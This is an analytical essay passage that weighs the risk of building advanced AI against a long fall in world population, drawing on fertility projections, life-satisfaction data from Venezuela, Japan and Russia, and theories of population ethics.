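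The argument plausibly explains how errors could persist, but Hanson hasn't measured much of it. His theory depends heavily on selection among whole groups having done more than selection within them. When Ivan asked whether the difference was tenfold or more like 20%, Hanson called it substantial and said he would have to go back to the papers. Ivan also objected that ideas cross cultural boundaries easily, as when finance departments learn more from other companies' finance departments than from their own engineers. Hanson agreed that the scale of selection differs from one behaviour to another. Weak selection also doesn't by itself imply low fertility, since customs that drift at random could as easily have drifted towards large families.

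All three accounts concern falling fertility, so it would be a mistake to add them up as separate risks. Hanson tries to explain the fall, Geruso and Spears project it forward, and Jones works out what it does to growth. If fertility recovers, most of the danger in all three goes away. Alexander's other worries, about tyranny and decaying institutions, don't depend on fertility in this way, but the forum reader found the least evidence for them.

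### Extinction, recovery or a very long decline

Hanson doesn't expect humanity to die out. He told Ivan that insular religious groups with high birth rates would replace the present civilisation, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire after doubling in number every 20 years for three centuries. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, have also doubled about every 20 years for over a century and now number 400,000. The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing similarly fast.

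At that rate the Amish would number about 400 million in 200 years and pass 2 billion in about 250. The main projection in *With a Whimper* has the rest of the world falling to something over 2 billion at around the same time. The two forecasts can't both be right, so either the Amish stop doubling so quickly or the world's population is growing again before 2300. If the doubling time lengthened to 40 years, the Amish would number only about 110 million in 2350 and wouldn't overtake everyone else until late in the following century.

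Geruso and Spears don't think such groups will stop population decline. For that to happen, a group's fertility would have to stay high and its children would have to stay in the group. They say that high fertility used to mean six children per woman, now means 2.5, and may soon mean 1.8. In India, fertility is falling in all sixteen groups they compared by religion, region and education. The number of children people have is also only weakly related to the number their parents had. In countries with fewer than three births per woman, the larger families of some groups raise average fertility by about 4%. They cite simulations in which a high-fertility minority takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

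A 4% rise would lift fertility only from 1.66 to 1.73. If selection added another 4% in every generation, fertility would return to replacement in about six generations, or less than two centuries. No country has yet shown a steady rise of this kind, and so far the general fall in fertility has outweighed any such effect. But while a decline could last a century if most groups had small families, it could last a thousand years only if no group on Earth, however small or isolated, both kept its fertility above replacement and held on to its children. The Amish have done both for a century, although the Americans around them have not.

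A civilisation rebuilt by such groups might be very different from ours. Hanson expects the Amish and the Haredim to care little for open inquiry or democracy. He also thinks they would eventually grow rich, trade widely, merge into one culture and decline too. He expects this cycle to repeat until someone finds a remedy. Ivan replied that this didn't sound too bad, at least compared with extinction.

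Humanity would be hard to wipe out even in a sudden collapse, which is a different problem from gradual decline. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that if a catastrophe killed over 90% of people, some groups would probably survive the following decades. Rebuilding could take much longer. At medieval growth rates, a population of one billion would take about 2,000 years to reach eight billion again. It would take only three generations if each woman had four surviving children, but survivors used to small families might not want large ones. They would also have less easy-to-reach coal and oil than people had in 1800. A gradual decline would leave the machines, books and most of the skills in place, so people wouldn't have to reinvent industry and would need only a lasting rise in fertility to recover.

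The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* prompted the chapter by Geruso and Spears, discusses depopulation in connection with economic stagnation. A civilisation that stops advancing after it has invented dangerous technologies, but before it has invented good defences, has to live with the danger for as long as the stagnation lasts. If such technologies had a 10% chance of causing extinction each century, the total risk would be 27% over three centuries and 65% over ten. At 1% per century, the totals would be about 3% and 10%. A long decline could therefore be quite safe or quite deadly, depending on a risk that nobody knows well.

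The risk need not stay constant. A smaller population might find it harder to contain a plague or feed itself after a supervolcano erupts. But it would have fewer people capable of designing a plague and would invent new weapons more slowly. If a deadly invention takes a certain amount of human work, halving the population roughly doubles the time until it arrives, so about the same number of people live before then.

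### How likely is each outcome?

The figures in the table are rough judgements, made on the assumption that nobody ever builds advanced AI. Extinction in the middle of a long decline lowers the value of that decline, *D*, and is left out of *e* to avoid counting the same deaths twice.

| Outcome without advanced AI | Defensible range |
|---|---|
| Extinction within a century (*e*) | 1% to 25% |
| Decline that begins within a century, if a long fall in population is enough (*d*) | 60% to 90% |
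| Decline that begins within a century, if living standards or institutions must also get worse for generations (*d*) | 5% to 30% |
| World population growing again by 2300, after a decline | 10% to 50% |
| Recovery at some time before extinction, after a decline | 50% to 95% |

Demography has almost no effect on the range for *e*. Even at South Korean fertility, there would be more than 10 million births a year until 2270, so extinction within a century would need a plague, a war or something else that kills quickly. The top of the range comes from Alexander's paragraph, if we read it as giving engineered plagues half of his 50 points. The bottom reflects the views of people such as Millwood and Hanson, who think these dangers are smaller than many in their circles believe, though neither gives a number.

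The two ranges for *d* differ because a falling population is much easier to predict than falling living standards. Nearly every forecast has the population shrinking by late this century, and Raftery and Ševčíková give a 90% probability that fertility will stay low until 2300. In the equations of *The End of Economic Growth*, incomes rise to a plateau. They fall only if one adds lost knowledge, lost scale or political decay. Ageing makes political decay more likely because fewer workers will have to support more pensioners, which dpa-AFX reports is already straining German pensions and health care. On the narrower meaning of decline, *e* and *d* reach Alexander's 50% only if both are near the top of their ranges.

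The same demographers' forecast implies about a 10% chance of recovery by 2300, while Hanson's doubling rate would make recovery more likely than not. The upper estimate is 50%, lower than his rate implies, because fertile groups may shrink or lose their children to the wider culture. Recovery looks more likely over thousands of years, since one lasting exception to the decline would be enough, but the lower estimate is still only 50% because of the dangers of a long wait.

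The definition of decline need not affect whether building AI comes out ahead, provided *D* changes along with *d*. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 20%, the chance of extinction without AI is 5%, and *G* and *F* are both 1. If only harsh decline counts, with a 15% chance, and everything else counts as going well, the break-even value D* is 0. If mere shrinkage also counts, bringing *d* to 80%, D* is about 0.81. The two results agree if gentle shrinkage is worth as much as flourishing, because 65 percentage points worth 1 and 15 worth 0 also average about 0.81. On the total view, gentle shrinkage is worth less than flourishing, since fewer people would live. But anyone who takes the 80% from demographers and the value from conditions in Venezuela is combining the probability of the broad kind of decline with the value of the harsh kind.

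## How well do people live in a declining society?

Some societies have shrunk or grown much poorer, and in the recent cases interviewers asked people how their lives were going. The answers can help put a value on decline only if we know which score marks a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

### Where life stops being worth living

Most of the scores here come from the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people a year in most countries. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on now. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, report average scores for 2023–25 ranging from 7.8 in Finland to 1.4 in Afghanistan.

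The ladder has no step marked "neutral", so researchers have asked people where it should be. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates, most from small or unpublished surveys.

| What people had to judge | Average answer (0–10) | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
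| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| The lowest acceptable level for living another year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

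The unweighted average is 2.8, but it depends on how many surveys of each kind exist. Answers to the questions about death or non-existence are 2.5 or below, while answers to the other two are above 5. Weighting by sample size gives 2.6, but nearly nine-tenths of that weight comes from the two questions with 1,800 respondents, both from one unpublished study.

None of the questions is quite right for finding the neutral level. People can want to go on living even when their life is bad for them overall, so questions about death could put the neutral level too low. But people can also be dissatisfied with their life and still get a lot out of it, so 5.3 could be too high. Dupret and Plant point out that where the neutral level lies depends partly on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, the middle of a happiness scale is a natural zero, but if it is a person's own judgement of their life,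 people can arguably decide for themselves where the neutral level is.

The national averages give a rough check on where to set the neutral level. With a neutral level of 6.05, the average person's life would be bad in 82 of the 147 countries that Helliwell and colleagues rank, including Portugal and South Korea. At 5.3 that would be true of 53 countries, and at 2.8 only of Afghanistan. A neutral level of 0 has the opposite problem, because no life could then be bad, even one of constant agony. I use 2.8 as the working figure below, with 1.3 and 5.3 as alternatives.

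### Venezuela before, during and after the collapse

Venezuela's yearly output fell from $373 billion in 2012 to $43 billion in 2020, according to Gallup's *Decade of Distress Clouds Venezuela's Future*. For a population of roughly 30 million, that is a fall from about $12,000 a person to about $1,500. Exchange rates exaggerate the drop, but output still fell by around three-quarters after adjusting for prices. About 8 million people have left the country since 2015.

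The ladder scores and life expectancies in the next table come from Happy Planet Index's *Venezuela*, which combines Gallup's polls with UN estimates. Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they rate their life today at least a 7 and expect it to be at least an 8 in five years. The 2016 food figure comes from Gallup's *Venezuelans' Life Ratings Crumble With Their Country*.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2025 |
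|---|---|---|---|
| Average ladder score | 7.1 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Thriving | 57% | 13% | 38% |
| Lacked money for food at times in the past year | n/a | 80% | 60% |
| Life expectancy (years) | 73.1 | 72.0 | 72.8 |

At the time, no other country's ratings had fallen so far so fast in the decade Gallup had been polling. Yet the 2016 average was still above a neutral level of 2.8, though well below 5.3. Ratings have since recovered, but unevenly. The average for 2023–25 is 5.8, but the score for 2024 was only 5.3. Gallup did its 2025 interviews in June and July, before American forces captured President Maduro in January 2026 and before two earthquakes in June 2026 killed more than 6,000 people.

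Venezuela's fall in life expectancy looks surprisingly small, though the figures may be wrong. Doocy, Page and colleagues (2022), in *Venezuela*, cite signs that it fell by 3.5 years compared with the previous generation. Paníz-Mondolfi, Chaccour and colleagues (2026), in *When the earth shakes on fragile foundations*, put infant mortality at 20 to 25 deaths per 1,000 births in 2022, which is 30–60% higher than in 2011. They also note that the country went a decade without epidemiological bulletins, so every estimate is uncertain. Still, a health system can fail many families without changing life expectancy much. Even the higher infant mortality figure means about nine more deaths per 1,000 births, which lowers average lifespan by only about 0.7 years.

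The wording of the question also matters. World Database of Happiness' *Study Latinobarómetro (2016)* records another 2016 survey, which asked Venezuelans how satisfied they were with their lives. Twenty-eight per cent were very satisfied and 20% were not at all satisfied. The average works out at 5.6 on a 0–10 scale, compared with 4.0 on Gallup's ladder. Perhaps people who remembered 2012 could easily imagine a much better life, and so put themselves low on a ladder with the best possible life at the top.

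### Shrinking without getting poorer

Japan's population peaked at about 128 million around 2010 and has since fallen by about five million. Life expectancy is about 85, and income per person has kept rising slowly. On the podcast Capitalisn't, the historian Niall Ferguson takes Japan as a preview of an ageing world in which schools become care homes, and calls a shrinking world "a rather desolate prospect". The economist Luigi Zingales, a co-host, suggests that such a world would have cheaper housing and less crowded beaches, and that income per person could keep growing.

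Japan's ladder score is 6.1, a little above South Korea's and well below Finland's. That is mediocre for such a rich country, but hard to attribute to its shrinking population. Helliwell and colleagues find that East Asian countries score only slightly below what their incomes, health and social conditions predict, and that the gap may partly reflect how people there talk about their lives.

Eastern Europe is a stronger test. The five countries whose scores have risen most since 2006–10 are Serbia, Bulgaria, Georgia, Latvia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. All five have lost population over that time, some by more than a tenth. So people's lives can get much better while their country's population shrinks. But many emigrants went to richer countries nearby, and trade with those countries helped raise incomes at home.

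These declines are also at an early stage. Japan has lost about 4% of its people, whereas in Geruso and Spears's main projection each generation is about a fifth smaller than the last. In Jones's model, incomes level off rather than fall, but no country has yet gone through several generations of population decline.

### Russia in the 1990s and Europe after Rome

Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to about 58 in 1994. Most of the extra deaths were among men of working age, from heart disease, alcohol, accidents and violence. Life expectancy for the whole population didn't return to its 1990 level until about 2011. In the World Values Survey, Russians' average life satisfaction on a 1–10 scale fell from about 5.4 in 1990 to about 4.5 in 1995. The 1995 figure is equivalent to about 3.9 on a 0–10 scale, close to Venezuela's lowest ladder score.

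Russia's output fell by about 40%, much less than Venezuela's, but its life expectancy fell more. The death toll of a decline evidently depends on much besides income, such as how heavily people drink. Russia's ladder score is now 5.8, almost the same as Venezuela's.

Archaeologists have used bones to study how well western Europeans lived after the fall of Rome. Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, and several studies have found that people were a little taller in the centuries after Roman rule than during it. Over the same period, towns shrank and good pottery, tiled roofs and coins became scarcer. One explanation for the difference in height is that fewer people were sharing the land, so they had more meat and milk, and fewer of them lived in crowded, unhealthy cities.

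There are other explanations. Taller migrants from the north may have raised the average height, and if more sickly children died young, the surviving adults would be taller. Many infections and injuries also kill without marking the skeleton. The bones are decent evidence that a poorer, simpler economy didn't leave the survivors badly fed, but they can't show how many people died during the decline, or whether the survivors were happy, frightened or free.

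### From scores to the value of a life

A simple way to value a life is to subtract the neutral level from the average score and multiply by the years lived. In an example from Dupret and Plant, thirty years at a score of 7 are worth 60 points if the neutral level is 5, and 150 points if it is 2.

Finland serves here as the flourishing society, with a score of 7.76 and a life expectancy of about 82 years. If the neutral level is 2.8, a Finnish life is worth about 407 points. A Venezuelan life, with the 2023–25 average score of 5.76 and a life expectancy of 72.7 years, is worth about 215 points, or 0.53 of a Finnish one. The table repeats the calculation for other neutral levels and includes Japan for comparison.

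| Neutral level | Venezuela, 2016 | Venezuela, 2023–25 | Japan, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 2.8 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 5.3 | −0.46 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Raising the neutral level takes the same number of points off every year of life, so it removes a larger share of a low score than of a high one. The first row corresponds to the "Happy Life Years" in Hot or Cool Institute's *The 2026 Happy Planet Index Methodology Paper* (2026), which are life expectancy multiplied by the ladder score, with no neutral level subtracted.

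The differences are large enough to affect the choice about AI. The break-even value was 0.6 using Alexander's figures, with all 50 points assigned to decline and equally good futures with and without AI. If a declining world had as many people as a flourishing one and they lived like Venezuelans in 2023–25, its value would be just below 0.6 with a neutral level of 2.8 and just above it with a level of 1.3. No survey so far can settle which level is right.

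Life expectancy matters much less. If Venezuelans lived 3.5 years less than the UN estimates, 0.53 would become 0.50. The 2016 column describes a worse life than people had, because it assumes that the country's worst score lasted a whole lifetime. Venezuela's average score from 2016 to 2025 was 5.2. All these figures assume that a step on the ladder is worth the same at the bottom as at the top. Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* found only tentative support for this assumption.

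### People below the average

A society's average can be above the neutral level even when many of its people have bad lives. Suppose 30% of a population are at 1 on the ladder and the other 70% are at 5.3. The average is 4.0, the same as Venezuela's in 2016. If the neutral level is 2.8, the average is 1.2 points above neutral, even though 30% of the people are well below it.

The real distribution in 2016 is only partly known. The news agency UPI (2017) reported that Gallup classed 28% of Venezuelans as "suffering", 59% as "struggling" and 13% as "thriving". Gallup counts people as suffering if they rate both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or below. Some of them were therefore above 2.8, while someone who rated their present life at 1 but expected to reach 6 would count as struggling.

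In Afghanistan the average itself is below most estimates of the neutral level. Crabtree, in *Inside Afghanistan*, reported that 85% of Afghans were suffering in 2018 and none were thriving. The average for 2023–25 is 1.4, almost 2.7 points lower than the one published in 2013. For women it is 1.26, the score at which the British respondents in the pilot survey said life was no longer worth living. Poverty alone doesn't explain this, since Malawi and Sierra Leone are also very poor and score about 3.3. Afghanistan has had decades of war, and its government now bars women from most of public life. If decline brought that kind of rule to the whole world, *D* could well be negative.

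### When the whole world declines

Venezuelans could leave, and millions did. In late 2018, 36% told Gallup that they wanted to. Pollsters interview only residents, so the national average excludes emigrants. If the 8 million who left had stayed and scored 4, the 2023–25 average would have been about 5.4 instead of 5.8, and the relative value of a life would have been 0.46 instead of 0.53. This estimate leaves out the money emigrants send home and the extra strain on food and hospitals if they had all stayed.

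Other countries also sent help. Paníz-Mondolfi and colleagues report that eleven international field hospitals went to Venezuela after the earthquakes, and the Global Fund paid to keep treatment going for people with HIV and tuberculosis. Other countries had developed the drugs and could afford to give them away. In a worldwide decline, perhaps no country could do either, so the same loss of income could do more damage.

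A slow decline might be easier to live with in other ways. Venezuelans lost most of their income within a few years and could see their neighbours doing better. People born a century into a worldwide decline would have no richer country to envy and no memory of better times, though some might find less meaning in life if they expected no future. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, says the Amish way of life seems fine, although the interviewer wouldn't choose it. Amish people have grown up with it, and many would presumably put themselves fairly high on the ladder.

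If people in a long decline did rate their lives highly, their ratings would be hard to interpret. Someone who has never heard of antibiotics may be perfectly satisfied with a life in which two of their children died of infections. Their rating is accurate if welfare is a person's own judgement of their life, but too high if health and the survival of one's children matter regardless of what people are used to.

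## What is a shrinking population worth under different theories of population ethics?

Survey scores give a rough value for one life in a declining society. The value of the society's whole future, *D*, also depends on how many people will live in it and on whether extra births make the world better. Philosophers disagree so much about extra births that they dispute even whether *D* is positive or negative.

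Consider three futures that start from today. Lives are scored so that 0 is neutral and 10 is about as good as life in Finland now. In the declining future, 30 billion more people are born, roughly the total in Geruso and Spears's projections, and each life scores 6. (If the neutral level is 2.8 on Gallup's ladder, Venezuelan lives in 2023–25 would score about 5.3 on this scale.) In the flourishing future, 100 billion more people are born, and each life scores 10. In the third, nobody else is born. Suppose for now that everyone alive today has the same life in all three.

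If the population held steady at eight billion and each person lived eighty years, there would be 100 billion lives in about 1,000 years, which is not an especially long future. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing extinction, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and humanity can expect (1 − r)/r more centuries. Expecting ten more centuries corresponds to a risk of about 9% per century.

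The table gives the value of decline on each theory, with extinction at 0 and, where possible, flourishing at 1.

| Theory | How it values an outcome | Value of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Sum of everyone's welfare | 0.18 |
| Critical-level view, level of 4 | Sum of everyone's welfare minus 4 per person | 0.10 |
| Critical-level view, level of 8 | Sum of everyone's welfare minus 8 per person | −0.30 |
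| Average view, if past lives averaged 3 | Welfare per person who ever lives | 0.19 |
| Average view, if past lives averaged 8 | Welfare per person who ever lives | −0.44 |
| Variable-value view, if past lives averaged 3 | Average welfare times a factor that grows ever more slowly with population | 0.20 |
| Person-affecting view | Welfare of people who exist whatever we choose | 0, and flourishing is also 0 |
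| Asymmetry between good and bad lives | Bad lives make the world worse, good ones don't make it better | No agreed number |

On the total view, decline is better than extinction if the lives in it are good on average. On the average and critical-level views, decline can be worse than extinction even if every life in it is good. On person-affecting views, the 30 billion future lives in decline have zero value, but so do the 100 billion lives in the flourishing future.

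### The total view and Parfit's two wars

For *n* people with lifetime welfare w₁, w₂ and so on, the total view's formula is:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

People who live the same lives in all three futures don't affect the comparison. The declining future adds 30 billion × 6 = 180 billion points, and the flourishing one adds 100 billion × 10 = 1,000 billion. If *F* is 1, *D* is therefore 0.18.

Lives in decline are 60% as good as flourishing ones, so most of the shortfall comes from there being fewer lives. With Alexander's 2023 figures, all 50 points on decline and *G* equal to *F*, the break-even value was 0.6. Someone who looked only at the quality of life would therefore judge building AI and not building it equally good, but on the total view building AI is clearly better.

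That result assumes the decline never ends in recovery. Suppose instead that recovery has a 50% chance, the bottom of the range given earlier, and that the recovered civilisation has the same 100 billion lives as the flourishing future. *D* is then 0.68, and not building AI is better. Changing the score for people in decline to 5 or 7 matters much less, since it only moves the original *D* of 0.18 to 0.15 or 0.21.

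In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for treating extinction as much worse than a catastrophe that some people survive. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last far longer.

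Suppose each of the eight billion people alive today has 5 points of good life left. Killing 99% of them would remove about 40 billion points. If the survivors would have rebuilt and gone on to the flourishing future, killing them too would remove another 1,000 billion points, 25 times as much.

But if the survivors and their descendants have 1.66 children per woman, as in Geruso and Spears's main example, eighty million people will have about 1% as many descendants as eight billion would. Peace followed by decline is then worth 220 billion points, the war that kills 99% of people leaves 2.2 billion, and the war that kills everyone leaves none. Nearly all the loss comes from killing the first 99%, so the people Parfit disagreed with would be right. His ranking depends on the population recovering, which he could reasonably expect in 1984, when world fertility was well above replacement.

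The total view's most famous problem is what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. A future with 11 trillion lives at 0.1 each has 1,100 billion points, more than the flourishing future's 1,000 billion. Parfit later described such a life as one without suffering, but containing nothing except "muzak and potatoes". In a milder case, closer to the subject here, a poor, stagnant world that lasted long enough to have 200 billion lives at 6 would also be better than the flourishing one. Many people could accept that, but the same arithmetic implies that the future with 11 trillion lives at 0.1 is better too.

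Some philosophers keep the total view but change how they measure welfare. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a version that gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as creativity and understanding and one for simpler pleasures. It ranks outcomes by total higher goods and uses simpler pleasures only to break ties. No number of lives with only simpler pleasures can then outweigh a single life with some higher good. If people in a declining society still make music and understand the world, *D* remains an ordinary fraction of *F*. If decline left them with only simpler pleasures, their society would still be better than extinction but worth less than any fraction of *F*, however small.

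Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone with a worse life. They might count the square root of each good life's score, which raises *D* only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.23. Their formula also gives a bad life more weight than a good life equally far from neutral, so *D* falls if many lives are below neutral despite the average of 6.

Mogensen points out that the usual case for human survival leaves out animals. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, about 30 for each American, or 2,400 over an eighty-year life. If each chicken's life scored −1/400 on the scale used here, 2,400 chickens would cancel out one human life worth 6. But it isn't clear that their lives are bad, and Norwood and Lusk, two economists Mogensen cites, concluded that they aren't, since the birds have plenty of food and 95% survive until slaughter. A poorer society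 would probably also eat less meat.

### Critical levels

The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount *c* from every life before adding them up:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

Adding a person whose life scores at the critical level, *c*, makes the world neither better nor worse. The total view sets *c* at 0. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend a positive level, partly because it favours long lives. On the total view, one life worth 10 is as good as two half-length lives worth 5 each. With a critical level of 2, the long life adds 8 and the two short ones together add 6.

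A positive level also blocks the original repugnant conclusion, because lives barely above neutral count against an outcome. But it lowers the value of decline proportionally more than the value of flourishing. *D* is 0.15 at a level of 2, 0.10 at 4 and 0 at 6. At 8, each life in the declining future counts as −2 and each flourishing life as +2, so *D* is −0.30. At that level, it would have been better if none of the 30 billion people in the declining future had been born, even though all of their lives are good for them.

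The same formula leads to the *sadistic conclusion*. At a level of 8, adding the 30 billion good lives lowers the value of the world by 60 billion, while adding one billion lives of misery at −10 lowers it by only 18 billion. So if those were the only two choices, it would be better, by this formula, to create the miserable people. The problem remains at lower levels. At 2, for example, it arises for lives between 0 and 2.

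A vast population just above the critical level can still be better than a small, excellent one, so the level has to be high enough to avoid a version of the repugnant conclusion. But the higher the level, the more good lives count as bad additions. Mogensen thinks nearly all wild animals, and possibly many people alive today, would fall below a level that satisfied most people's intuitions. The philosopher John Broome accepts a positive level but thinks its location is vague, according to *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, a discussion of his book *Weighing Lives*. If the vague zone ran from 2 to 7, there would be no definite answer to whether a declining future whose lives were at 6 was better than extinction.

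### Averages that include the dead

On the average view, the value of an outcome is total welfare divided by the number of people:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Averaging welfare requires deciding whom to include. If the average covers only future people, decline scores 6 and flourishing scores 10, but extinction has no average because there are no future people. Philosophers therefore usually average over everyone who ever lives, including the dead.

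Nobody knows how good the lives of the 120 billion people born so far were on average, and a great many died as children. If the average was 3, extinction leaves it at 3, decline raises it to 3.6 and flourishing raises it to about 6.2, so *D* is 0.19. If the average was 8, decline lowers it to 7.6 and flourishing raises it to 8.9, so *D* is −0.44. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) points out that living standards have risen so much that further generations at today's level would probably keep raising the average.

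On the average view, the value of people in 2300 depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which is strange. Parfit made this objection about the decision to have a child, to which their happiness is surely irrelevant. The average view also allows the sadistic conclusion, that adding a few terrible lives can be better than adding many lives that are worth living but slightly below average, because the terrible lives can lower the average by less.

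In Derek Parfit's "Hell Three" case, most people have lives far worse than nothing because tyrants torture them, and their children would suffer slightly less than they do. Having the children would raise the average, so on the average view it would make the world better. If the 120 billion past lives had an average welfare of −2, then 30 billion more at −1 would raise the average to −1.8, and on this view even a wretched decline would be better than extinction.

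Mogensen notes that most creatures with welfare have been wild animals, and that many species have vast numbers of young that almost all die early. If animals count, the average so far might be negative, even though human lives have mostly been better than that. Ordinary intuitions about adding unhappy people to raise the average are also less firm than philosophers expect. Mogensen and his colleagues found that people who compared concrete examples tended to approve of it. People asked in the abstract tended to disapprove, but only mildly, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was "very bad" and 4 was neutral.

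Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s. They multiply the average by a factor *g* that rises with the number of people but levels off:

V = average welfare × g(n)

One such factor is n / (n + 100), with *n* in billions. If past lives averaged 3, extinction is worth 1.64, decline 2.16 and flourishing 4.25, so *D* is 0.20. If past lives averaged 8, *D* is 0.11, still positive because the extra people make up for the lower average. With 120 billion past lives, this factor means that a new life improves the world if it scores more than about 55% of the past average.

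As the existing population grows, that percentage approaches 100 and the compromise turns into the average view. Counting animals would have the same effect. The sadistic conclusion also returns, because if past lives averaged 3, adding a billion lives at −1 would lower the value of the world from 1.64 to 1.62, while adding 300 billion at +1 would lower it further, to 1.27.

### People who will exist anyway

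Many people think that making people's lives better matters, but that creating more people with good lives does not. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up in 1973 by saying we are "neutral about making happy people". One way to make this view precise is *presentism*, which adds up welfare as the total view does but counts only people who are already born when the choice is made. Another is *necessitarianism*, which counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose.

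On either view, the 30 billion lives in the declining future and the 100 billion in the flourishing one add no value. If people stopped having children, and those alive today lived just as well as they otherwise would, extinction would be no worse than flourishing. This implication is the main drawback of these views. Many people find it hard to believe, though a few of the views' defenders accept it willingly.

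On presentism, which leaves out people who haven't been born yet, extinction in a war or a plague is much worse than a slow decline, because it kills people who already exist. Suppose the eight billion people alive today have 5 points of life still to come if civilisation flourishes, 4 if it declines and none if everyone dies soon. *D* is then 0.8, much higher than on the total view, because a slow decline mostly harms future people. With Alexander's 2023 figures and all 50 percentage points on decline, this value of *D* makes not building AI the better option, unless AI would make existing people's lives far longer or better, as it does in Bostrom's calculation.

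On presentism, which counts only people alive today, how bad extinction would be depends heavily on when it happens. A plague ninety years from now would shorten almost none of their lives by more than a few years, so it would hardly be worse than flourishing. Alexander spread his risks over a century, which is longer than most of these people will live.

Ignoring future people also means ignoring their suffering. If decline led to 30 billion lives at −5, those lives would still have a value of zero under presentism. Most people who share Narveson's intuition instead accept an *asymmetry*, in which adding a bad life makes the world worse but adding a good one doesn't make it better.

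The obvious way to apply the asymmetry is to count the bad lives and ignore the good ones. Suppose 5% of the people born in decline and 2% of those born in the flourishing future have lives at −6. Decline then contains 1.5 billion bad lives and is worth −9 billion points, while flourishing contains 2 billion and is worth −12 billion. Flourishing would be the worst of the three futures and extinction the best. Critics such as Nils Holtug have used cases like this to argue against the asymmetry.

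Mogensen thinks they are mistaken, drawing on an argument in Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005). Calling added good lives "neutral" can't mean that a world with them is exactly as good as one without them. If it did, adding 30 billion people at 6 would be as good as adding nobody, and so would adding the same people at 10. The two futures would then be equally good, even though the added people are better off in the second. The asymmetry's defenders can avoid this by holding that a world with extra good lives is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one without them.

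Treating the addition of a good life as neutral has an odd consequence. Suppose a woman has a life worth 5. In a second outcome, her life is the same, but a man also exists with a life worth 1. In a third, both have lives worth 4. The third outcome is better than the second, because the total is higher and they share it equally. The second isn't worse than the first, because it only adds a good life. So the third can't be worse than the first either, even though the woman is worse off and adding the man is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out a real loss.

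If neutrality is greedy, then 28.5 billion good lives might cancel out the harm of 1.5 billion bad ones, and the asymmetry doesn't show that extinction is best. But greedy neutrality can also cancel out benefits. Suppose the woman's life is worth 5 if she lives alone, and 6 if the man also exists with a life worth 1. An outcome in which both have 5 would be better than the one with 6 and 1, but no better than the woman living alone. So the outcome with 6 and 1 can't be better than her living alone, even though she gains a point and nobody loses anything.

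On this reading, *D* has no numerical value to enter in the break-even formula. A declining future with some bad lives may be neither better nor worse than extinction, and the same can be true of a flourishing one. Broome concludes that we should give up neutrality. Rabinowicz (2009) argues in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that neutrality, correctly interpreted, survives Broome's objections.

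The philosopher Johann Frick defends the asymmetry and still thinks we should prevent extinction. He argues that humanity itself is valuable, because of its capacities for thought, feeling and morality, and that we should preserve valuable things. Many people likewise want humanity to carry on but don't particularly want there to be as many humans as possible. Decline also looks much better on this view than on the total view, because two billion people keep humanity going as well as ten billion do. *D* could therefore be close to *F* for as long as humanity survives.

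Mogensen doubts that this is enough. If neutrality is greedy, the added lives could cancel out the value of humanity's survival as well. He also questions whether humanity is valuable overall. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Humans are also driving other species to extinction, which should trouble anyone who wants to preserve valuable things.

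### If we don't know which theory is right

*Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) finds serious objections to all the main theories. Philosophers have also proved that no theory can satisfy all of the conditions in certain sets, even though each condition looks compelling by itself. Someone may still find a better theory, but it will have to reject something that many people believe. Certainty about any one theory seems unjustified, but decisions about AI can't wait until philosophers agree.

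Greaves and Ord examine a method that treats moral uncertainty like any other kind. We multiply the value each theory assigns to an option by our *credence* in that theory, meaning how likely we think it is to be true, and add up the results. The difficulty is finding a common unit of value. The total view and presentism have a natural one, because both assign the same value to a point of welfare for someone alive today and differ only on whether future people count.

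This example uses Alexander's 2023 figures again, with all 50 points assigned to decline, *G* equal to *F* and an AI catastrophe that kills everyone soon. Existing people would have 40 billion points still to come in the flourishing future and 32 billion in decline.

| In billions of points | Flourishing | Decline | Building AI | Not building AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1,040 | 212 | 832 | 626 |
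| Presentism | 40 | 32 | 32 | 36 |

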